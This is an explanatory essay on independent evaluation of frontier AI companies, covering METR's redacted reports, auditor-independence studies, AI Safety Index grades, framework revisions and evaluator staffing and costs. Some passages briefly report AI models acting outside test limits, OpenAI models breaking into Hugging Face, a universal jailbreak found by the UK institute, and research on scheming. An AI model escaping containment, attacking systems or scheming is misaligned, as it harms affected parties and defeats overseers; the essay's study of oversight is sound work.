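METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on how fast the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said METR's researchers "had complete independence to form their own conclusions". That seems right, but readers need the evidence to judge whether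 the conclusions are sound.

The public argument that followed shows how much this matters. Benchmark scores were the main evidence left in the report. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he thought the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR hadn't based its estimate mainly on the scores, which were just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

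Outsiders could therefore check part of the estimate. They had much less information for checking METR's best guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for that figure.

Anthropic hasn't always used its power to redact. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of one section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. The review relied only on the internal version of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that none of the four companies involved redacted anything important to the report's conclusions,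 except where it notes otherwise.

METR charged no fee in any of these cases, but the share of its key evidence that readers could see ranged from nearly all to less than half. Most of the difference is probably due to the subject, because rivals would gain a lot from details of how a company trains better models and very little from a critique of its argument about misalignment.

### How far METR's record goes

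METR's reviews show that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public. They also give some evidence that evaluators don't lose access for doing so. Three months after the harsh review in May, Anthropic let METR begin 11 weeks of work with its internal data, and in October it gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. But this is only one company in an unusual year. Shutting out the best-known evaluator would have looked terrible after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

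Nobody knows whether a paid evaluator would have said the same things, because none has reviewed the same reports with the same access. Accenture might also have pointed out the missing survey answer, since a counting mistake doesn't embarrass a client much. It's less clear that a firm hoping for more work would have written that its client's public report understated something so important.

A sceptic could also argue that METR has been rather gentle with Anthropic. In both May and November, it criticised the company's reasoning or reporting and then agreed that the risk was low. The published evidence doesn't show whether METR was being lenient or the risk really was low.

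METR may also lean the other way. Several of its donors worry about people losing control of AI, so a finding that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development would be unlikely to disappoint them. The best evidence against this comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in thezvi that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic also had some reason to welcome the finding. Potential investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast, even though the same report embarrassed the company over what it had told the public.

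The accounting research points to a risk that METR's rules on money don't cover. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who met its team frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, within a scope agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics. The work would have been much worse without this help. But Bazerman and his co-authors thought this kind of involvement would make auditors lose their impartiality, and METR would have worked just as closely with Anthropic if it had charged a fee.

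A redaction notice covers only what the company took out. It doesn't show whether the evaluator, hoping to be invited back, skipped a question or softened a sentence before sending the draft.

### From pollution and bonds to AI

The Gujarat experiment worked because a second team could check whether an auditor had told the truth by returning to the same outlet with the same instruments a few days later. Some AI evaluations can be checked this way, such as a benchmark score on a public model, but judgements about a company usually can't. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall. Two honest teams could reach different conclusions from such evidence.

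The experiment also didn't vary auditors' access, so it can't show what effect access has. The audit rules already entitled auditors to visit the plant and take samples, whoever paid them. The Gujarat results are therefore consistent with the view that access gives AI companies more power than fees do. The closest parallel is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. AI companies also know when their evaluators will arrive.

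The number of companies being evaluated matters too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of plants, so an auditor could usually risk upsetting one plant. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a random draw would soon bring an evaluator back to a company it had already criticised. The evaluator would still have to keep that company's staff willing to talk.

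Bond rating is a better match in this respect, because a few agencies make difficult judgements about repeat clients. If Strobl and Xia's pattern holds for AI, the amount of business at stake matters more than whether the evaluator is paid at all. A small fixed fee from one of 30 clients would be fairly harmless, while Accenture's other business with Anthropic would be more worrying. A disclosure rule would then be more useful if it required evaluators to publish the share of their income that depends on each company, including income from other work.

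Researchers eventually learn which bond ratings were too generous, because borrowers default and agencies downgrade their bonds. But someone evaluating an AI company who wrongly agrees that the risk of a catastrophe is very low will most likely never find out, because even a badly managed risk usually doesn't lead to a disaster in any given year.

Someone also has to act on what honest audits find. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant's electricity cut off, and it gave its harshest penalties to plants far above the pollution limit, which is probably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. Few governments can yet penalize an AI developer in a similar way, so better incentives for evaluators might produce more accurate reports without making the companies any safer.

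### An experiment that could settle it

A good study would need to create cases where the researchers already know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposes that whoever hires a monitor should secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. Researchers could test evaluators of AI companies this way by planting errors in a company's draft risk report, such as a miscounted survey, a test that never ran or a safeguard that doesn't cover internal use. The evaluators would know that some documents contained planted errors, but not which ones.

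The researchers would then vary three things at random:

1. Either the company pays the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again, or a central pool pays and assigns the work.
2. Either the company decides whether the evaluator gets access next time, or the evaluator has a guaranteed right to return.
3. Either nobody repeats the work, or a second team rechecks a random sample.

Testing all eight combinations would show how much each change matters by itself. The first change still combines payment with assignment, because an evaluator whose client can drop it is hardly independent of the fee. Separating the two would require more groups. Researchers should also collect each evaluator's private notes. Comparing the notes with the published report would show which errors the evaluator noticed but left out and which it never saw, which would help distinguish deliberate softening from the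 unconscious kind.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose company payment made as much difference as Gujarat's whole package, with evaluators wrongly clearing 29% of flawed documents in one group and 6% in the other. The researchers would then need about 84 reviews, split evenly between the groups, to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). If the effect were half as big, they would need about 420 in total. Testing the other two changes wouldn't multiply the number of reviews needed, because each review would count towards all three comparisons. METR took just over a year to publish five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so the researchers would have to use much shorter reviews and recruit many evaluators beyond those who usually do this work.

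The fees and the chance of another contract would have to be real, or the evaluators would have nothing to lose by being honest. A company would also have to let researchers plant errors in its drafts, and then correct them all before anyone relied on the drafts.

Anthropic could run a simpler test next year. It already works with both METR and Accenture, so it could give them the same section of its next risk report and the same documents, and let each publish its review before seeing the other's. One pair of reviews would prove little, because the two organisations differ in much more than who pays them. States could run a better test. Connecticut, for example, could choose half of the assessments in its pilot at random, then assign and pay the auditors for those itself.

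## What lets an evaluation be repeated year after year?

An honest report shows where a company stood on one date. To find out whether the company is getting safer, someone has to evaluate it again using the same questions, kinds of evidence and standard, and with the same access. This also requires money, people who understand how the first evaluation worked, a record of what the evaluators did and, if the work happens inside the company, permission to return.

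An organisation that runs an evaluation for years will replace staff and improve its questions, and each change makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index use the same six domains and the same letter grades, but much else changed:

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
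|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence up to | June 24, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
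| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The questions changed least. Of the 33 indicators in Summer 2025, 31 remained a year later, including two that the institute had renamed. For the Winter edition, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added a set of safety benchmarks and three indicators of whether a company has signed particular pledges.

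An indicator can lose influence even when it is kept. In Summer 2025, a company's lobbying on AI safety laws was one of five indicators in the governance domain. By winter, it was one of ten in the information sharing domain. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so if a reviewer weighs all the indicators in a domain equally, the move halved lobbying's share of the score.

Only four reviewers graded all three editions: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for Winter 2025. By Summer 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left and Robert Trager had joined. The institute fairly called this panel "largely unchanged", but reviewers grade only the domains they know, so one newcomer could have a large effect on the grades in a domain that few others cover.

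DeepSeek's score shows how hard the results can be to interpret. It almost tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. The Future of Life Institute's Winter edition credited DeepSeek's staff with speaking more openly about risk and the company with helping to set standards, but these changes hardly seem enough to explain the jump. The institute had also changed how it assessed Chinese companies. In the Summer 2025 edition, it admitted that its Western approach might count against them. The Winter edition included a section on Chinese regulation, and Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, was on the panel. The score of Z.ai, another Chinese company, rose by 0.50 at the same time.

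### What 2.67 and then 2.66 can mean

Anthropic's overall score has barely moved in three editions, but its domain grades have:

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | A- | B+ |

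All six of Anthropic's grades changed between the last two editions. Two fell and four rose, and the changes almost cancelled out, so the steady total doesn't show that the company stayed the same.

A company can also get the same grade in different years for different behaviour. Anthropic got a C+ for risk assessment in Summer 2025, when reviewers praised it as the only company to run a trial with human participants to test whether its model raised the risk of bioterrorism. It got another C+ in Summer 2026, when no company had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. Its grade for safety frameworks rose in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

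A difference of 0.01 in the overall score is too small to mean anything. If one of five reviewers grading a domain raises Anthropic from B- to B, a step of 0.3, the domain's average rises by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01.

Comparisons within an edition are much more reliable than comparisons between editions, because one panel graded all the companies at about the same time. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.54 in Summer 2025 and by 0.36 and 0.38 in the next two editions, and Google DeepMind came third each time. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved its score. Companies may have become less careful, or the new panel may have been stricter. Reviewers may also have expected more because the models had become more dangerous. The grading scales describe absolute standards, but a reviewer still has to decide what counts as adequate for today's models.

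The institute could tell these explanations apart with fairly little work by asking each new panel to regrade a few companies on the previous edition's evidence, which it already publishes. If the Summer 2026 panel had given Anthropic's winter evidence 2.50, readers would know that the panel was stricter than the last one and that Anthropic had improved by about 0.16.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

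An index that relies on public documents can go ahead even if every company objects. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, needed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to agree, because it drew on their internal models and on non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. After METR wrote each company a private report, the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits.

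METR wants to repeat the assessment at regular intervals instead of waiting for companies to release new models, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026. This schedule suits comparison because METR can ask the same question in each round, whether a company's internal agents, running on whatever models it is using at the time, could start operating without human knowledge.

The pilot's terms were less suited to comparison. A company could redact or anonymise its non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR says it made some of these choices because it needed good working relationships. The choices probably helped persuade four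 rivals to take part, but readers of a second report would be unable to tell whether a new omission reflected a change at the company or a different judgement by METR.

Companies could also leave without a public announcement at any time before they approved the use of their information. This option will be less useful in future because readers now know who took part and would notice if one of the four were missing. They still wouldn't know whether it had refused to join or had left after reading its private report. METR could solve both problems by asking every company for the same list of information each time and publishing which items it received. It already thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose.

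### Standards for one evaluation

In 2025 Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Eight organisations founded the forum, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- enough access to the model, meaning at least the freedom to ask it whatever they like and ideally a view of its internal workings
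- enough computing power to explore and to refine their tests
- enough time to be thorough
- control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results
- openness about their methods

If two evaluations meet these conditions, readers have more reason to trust a comparison between them. But AEF-1 doesn't guarantee that the second one will happen, because an evaluator could meet every condition in March and have no right to return in September.

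A contract could give evaluators the right to return on a set date and to keep secure copies of the test materials. This would protect the next evaluation as well as the current one. Without the old materials, a new team would have to guess how the previous team had worked. Charnock and colleagues recommend that access agreements cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. They also warn that a company with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment.

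### When the company rewrites its promises

Companies' safety frameworks seem to give evaluators a ready-made set of fixed questions. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders check whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework. The paper comes mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A compliance review doesn't cover whether the commitments are good enough.

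In the simplest version of the review, one of the Big Four accounting firms would read documents such as organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. In the fullest version, accountants and specialists would also interview staff and examine technical systems. The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. Homewood and colleagues suggest doing the more ambitious versions every 12 months.

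They also suggest turning the framework into a list of controls and checking whether the company has put each one in place. This would make the review much easier to repeat, because next year's reviewers could go through the same items. Reviewers may also hear about problems that staff haven't reported to management, but staff may censor themselves, and reviewers could leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

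The company can rewrite the framework, which is a bigger problem for comparison. Suppose a framework promises outside testing before every release, and the company keeps that promise and passes its review. The next year it changes the promise to testing "where appropriate", skips the tests and passes again, so the review results don't show that outside testing has stopped.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how easily readers could spot such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and compared the changes with what the companies had announced. The companies didn't mention 30% of the important changes at all. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed. About three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce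 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

These figures depend on judgements about what counts as an important change. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who designed the rules, was the only person to check it. His corrections, though, mostly made the companies look more open. The basic problem is also easy to verify. In nine cases, a company had changed the text of a file while keeping the same web address or version label.

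*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ran into this problem when xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the analysis. The paper notes that a change may reflect something the company learned, or may affect only its public documents and not its practice. A good explanation helps outsiders tell the difference. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

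A company can explain a revision without listing every change. Zhu argues that the EU and California, which already require companies to justify revisions, should also require a complete list of changes. Anthropic comes closest to providing one, publishing a marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2.

Reviewers could also keep results comparable from year to year themselves, by judging each decision against the version of the framework in force that day and then reporting how the company would have done under the previous year's version. In the example above, readers would see that the company passes under its new framework and fails under its old one.

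### Who can run the test again

An evaluator can design an excellent test and still be unable to repeat it. Adan and colleagues studied this problem in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For each project, three researchers separately judged who controlled the design (what to test and how to score it) and who controlled the infrastructure (the computing power, data, funding and access to models). They then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

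African teams designed the benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench but relied on outside credits to run them. IrokoBench needed credits from five sources, each with its own application and end date. Adan and colleagues rated all three partially independent. Of the twelve projects they rated, only two controlled both design and infrastructure, and only those two rated high. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, using about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti, in South Africa, used its universities' hardware and some paid cloud computing, and volunteers labeled its data.

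In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. The whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics processor, so computing power wasn't always the obstacle.

Even the twelve most independent projects all ran on resources with an end date. None documented having all three of its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

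Adan and colleagues looked at three joint tests that government AI institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025, to see whether African poverty alone explained the pattern. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya started by labelling answers in Kiswahili, and by the third test it was building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks, and Kenya had no documented right to rerun them. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya was well placed to spot errors in scoring it didn't control. Canada, a rich country, has no documented role in running models either.

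In these cases, designing tests without the infrastructure to run them brought at most partial independence, though this result follows partly from how the study defines independence. The study also relied on public documents, which may omit some of what participants did, and Canada may have chosen its role. Even so, Kenya would apparently have to ask another institute to run a test if it wanted to know next year whether models had become better at phishing in Kiswahili.

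Adan and colleagues found no published joint testing exercise by the institutes after July 2025, so this work may have stalled. The network has since completed its first best-practice guidance, which the UK institute, AISI, expects will make evaluations easier to compare.

### Outlasting the founders

Ranking Digital Rights, an older index, has graded internet and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression since 2015. Rebecca MacKinnon founded it at New America, an American think tank. It continued after she left in 2021, with separate scorecards for technology and telecoms companies the next year. Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have provided most of its funding through grants, but it has no permanent source of money. AI Lab Watch, which depended on one person, stopped when he moved on.

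A programme's age alone says little about whether it could survive such a loss. Stronger evidence would come from four events:

- Someone other than the founder leads an edition, and the new team gets nearly the same results as the old one when it regrades old evidence.
- The programme loses its largest funder and still publishes on time.
- It publishes a harsh finding, and the company lets it back in without narrowing its access.
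- Strangers repeat an earlier round using only the published records.

METR has partly passed the third test, since Anthropic gave it more access after a critical review, though in an unusual year for the industry. It is also preparing for the other tests. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR says donors' support helped it hire an experienced chief operating officer and other operations staff. It has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, whose intended users include at least one government unit. But its founder, Beth Barnes, is still at METR, so nobody knows how well it would work without her.

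Research groups can grow for a long time on donations. GovAI was founded about ten years ago, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025. But a research group can change its subject when staff leave, while an index continues only if someone is willing to do the same work again.

Zhu's study is the best prepared for the fourth test. He released the framework versions he could collect, his coding rules and the scripts that calculate his results, so another researcher could add next year's revisions without his help. But he could no longer retrieve three known versions, and Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier texts of a separate compliance document while leaving its list of changes online. Evaluators therefore need to save companies' documents as they are published, including those nobody yet has a reason to study.

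## Is money, staff or access the limit on growth?

Evaluating the same companies repeatedly does not extend coverage to others. METR lists eight reviews and tests of a particular developer or model between March and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. Its Frontier Risk Report also covered Google and Meta, but METR lists no assessment of xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer in those months.

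People in the field disagree about what stops evaluators from doing more. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in October in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He asked who was paying the evaluators and how they would support themselves.

In September, Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR, which then had about 35 employees, was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised a lot of money, according to Business Standard.

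METR used to see access as the bigger limit. In an online discussion that seems to date from 2024, a member of its team wrote that companies' reluctance to share access and information held evaluation back more than METR's own capacity did. METR couldn't promise every big developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it thought companies were refusing things that would have taken METR very little work, such as letting it comment on a safety policy or have one employee observe from inside.

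METR's two answers are compatible, because the limit it faces has probably moved from access to staff as companies agreed to share more. When companies share nothing, a shortage of evaluators can't be what limits the work. Once Anthropic gave six people employee-level access and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, evaluators needed far more staff than METR's old list of small jobs would have required.

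Venkatasubramanian's answer still applies to smaller and newer groups, which can't raise $71 million in six months. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators have faced financial, capacity and information problems at the same time.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks most of the other problems stem from access. Companies share their unreleased models voluntarily, he said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows, limited use of models and expensive benchmarks to this arrangement. He was speaking in July, before the companies promised to embed evaluators, but those promises are also voluntary.

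### A small pool and rising pay

The author list of one paper shows how few people do this work and how they move between organisations. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer could argue that its model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Nine of the 15 authors worked at Apollo Research, and the others included one each from METR, Redwood Research and the UK institute. Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, and Tomek Korbak, then at the UK institute, later joined OpenAI, which fired them this autumn.

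Such moves can also help evaluators, since a former evaluator such as Korbak presumably knows what outsiders need to see when he becomes their contact at a company. But the moves make the shortage harder to solve with money. If METR hires someone from Apollo, the field as a whole doesn't grow.

METR has been raising its pay. In 2024, it advertised for a research scientist at $158,000 to $365,000. By March 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job offered $250,000 to $450,000, and by September its top advertised salary was $503,000. The top figure rose by 38% in about two years, though these were not all the same job.

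It's hard to say how much more AI companies pay than non-profits, partly because some of the companies' pay is likely to be in shares, which non-profits can't offer. Anthropic is about to sell its shares to the public.

Apollo Research is also short of staff. It wrote of its work on monitoring AI agents, "Our main blocker is having more hands on deck". In May it had three people in San Francisco and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). But Apollo said evaluations had become its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises, and it sells a monitoring product called Watcher. An evaluator's headcount can therefore greatly overstate how many people are free to evaluate companies.

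### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap, after which hiring more people wouldn't help.

The Substack writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Claude did most of the research, with some spot checks, and many releases are missing because nobody disclosed a window. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. These are some of the windows on the list:

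| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Access windows have been short since at least 2024 but have not steadily shrunk, and METR had an unusually long one for GPT-5. Apollo got early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

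Longer evaluation windows would require developers' staff to spend more time supervising evaluators, and could delay releases. Apollo now proposes examining training runs while they are still going. This doesn't delay a release, so it mostly avoids the problem of short windows, but it needs much deeper access.

The best evidence that access can still be the limit comes from Britain. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the model's safeguards across the board. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget planned years ahead, so neither money nor staff was the obvious obstacle.

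### What the computing might cost

AI companies' researchers use more AI than most evaluators could pay for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth of these researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day.

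Some tests are expensive because the evaluator has to buy the test materials. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would attack serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible version would mean buying the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

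### How many evaluators would it take?

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, amounts to two person-years of work. This gives a rough basis for estimating how many people the field needs. At that rate, assessing five developers twice a year would take 20 person-years annually. If four teams at each developer covered different questions, as four organisations are doing at OpenAI, the total would be 80.

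The table below adds rough costs. Staff costs are based on the $464,000 a year that AVERI, the auditing think tank, planned to spend per employee. Computing costs are based on the assumption that evaluators work 230 days a year and use as much AI as OpenAI's researchers do.

| | One team per developer | Four teams per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments a year | 10 | 40 |
| Person-years | 20 | 80 |
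| Staff cost | $9.3 million | $37 million |
| AI use, at the median researcher's rate | $2.8 million | $11 million |
| AI use, at the heaviest tenth's rate | $32 million | $129 million |

Twenty people is more than half of METR's staff, which includes people in policy and operations. Eighty is more than double its staff, and even the UK institute would have to move most of its technical staff onto the job to supply that many. The embedded work under way is much smaller. METR's six people at Anthropic for eight weeks come to about 0.9 person-years, and Apollo's pilot comes to two person-years. The other three organisations at OpenAI will add to the total, but probably not enough to reach 20.

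The estimate is probably too low. It includes only the time teams spend inside a company, but evaluators also have to prepare, write reports, argue about redactions and develop new tests. If that work took half their year, four teams per developer would require 160 people instead of 80, not counting managers, lawyers and security staff. The estimate also excludes the testing of finished models and covers only five developers, roughly the number that the FRONTIER Act would require to have an assessment every six months.

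Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that METR's six-person team at Anthropic may also be too small. But a team's second visit to a company should go faster than its first, and AI tools could do some of the reading.

Salaries look affordable, since the $37 million is about half of what donors promised METR in six months, although those promises may be spread over several years. But evaluators who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's busiest researchers would spend more than three times as much on it as on staff. Companies cover much of this cost by giving evaluators free tokens. If they stopped, money could quickly become the limit again, even for METR.

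### The cost of keeping secrets

Evaluators need good security before companies will trust them with unreleased models, and that security takes money and staff time. METR (2026) reports, for example, that its staff log in with a phishing-resistant method, mostly from approved devices, and can run only approved software on METR computers. Its researchers can read only the records of models they are cleared to see.

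Even so, METR (2026) reported two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR didn't notice, partly because its evaluations normally use so much AI and partly because the free credits had no spending limit. In May, METR learned that attackers were probing its systems. It also found that a bug had made some sensitive model output reachable from outside, although it believes nobody took any. It turned off most of its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

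METR has since hired a security lead and bought more help from consultants, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. That is a significant cost for an organisation of 35 people. A university team of five could hardly afford it, so security requirements will tend to concentrate the work in a few large evaluators.

Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the limits of the test. METR said at the end of that month that an initial scan had found no evidence of this in its own evaluations.

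Better security can't protect every secret that evaluators might learn. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as a model's design. A company can keep bulk data on its own machines and limit how much leaves. But once evaluators know a short secret, the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

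Apollo also argues that companies have little reason to open their training runs to outsiders who have no proven way of assessing them, and that outsiders can't develop one without seeing training runs. It suggests starting with old runs, where a leak would matter less, or sending tests for the developer to run itself. Sending tests carries less security risk, but evaluators will learn less if they can't follow up on strange results.

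### Training, licences and shared tools

California is trying to improve the supply of evaluators through regulation. The governor has signed laws on licensing and registration, and he asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) also reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

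A licence doesn't train anyone, and at first it may shrink the pool of evaluators by excluding people who can't yet qualify. In the longer run, it could bring in people from accounting, law or computer security by setting out what they need to learn. Apollo doesn't require a formal background in AI safety for its openings, and METR has turned some of its contractors into full-time employees. People from other fields could do much of the work of checking whether a company keeps its promises, which is largely reading records and interviewing staff, but judging whether a training run taught a model to deceive takes much rarer skills.

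Nobody knows exactly what to teach new evaluators, either. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results vary more as tests move from single models to groups of agents. If the methods are the limit, hiring more evaluators will mostly produce more results that are hard to interpret.

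Evaluators can also share software, such as the UK institute's Inspect and METR's Hawk. Apollo Research adopted Inspect in November 2024 and said it would contribute features. These tools help teams that test models much more than teams that mainly read incident reports, and testing still requires paying for tokens.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers methods rather than software. OpenAI has seen many outside tests go wrong and is well placed to explain why. But a company that helps decide how it should be evaluated may leave out questions it finds inconvenient, so evaluators should treat its advice as one source among several.

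Evaluators could also form consortia. Several small groups could share a security team, a secure office and a lawyer that none could afford alone. They could also negotiate together, which might help with Chan's problem, since a company can replace one evaluator it dislikes more easily than all of them. But members of a consortium might stop criticising each other's work. Under OpenAI's four agreements, by contrast, each evaluator negotiated its own terms, and the company ended up choosing how the evaluations fit together.

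### Using AI to evaluate AI

Evaluators already rely on AI because they can't read everything themselves. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on AI agents, and that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

AI is better at some parts of an evaluator's job than others. METR's progress report for March to June found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as people could easily check the result. They were much weaker at strategic judgement. An evaluator might therefore safely let AI build a test but still need people to interpret the results.

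AI companies are automating too. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 days of work by agents for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security. Evaluators have to examine what those agents did, so automation adds to their workload as well as helping them handle it.

Automation also brings security risks. METR's March incident began with a flaw in an app that a researcher had used AI to write.

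Evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate for the best AI tools. METR uses free tokens from developers for its research and engineering as well as its tests, so a company that withdrew them would slow METR's other work as well as the evaluation of that company's models. Privacy is also a problem, because an evaluator working with OpenAI's secrets can't simply send them to Anthropic's model and will probably have to use OpenAI's.

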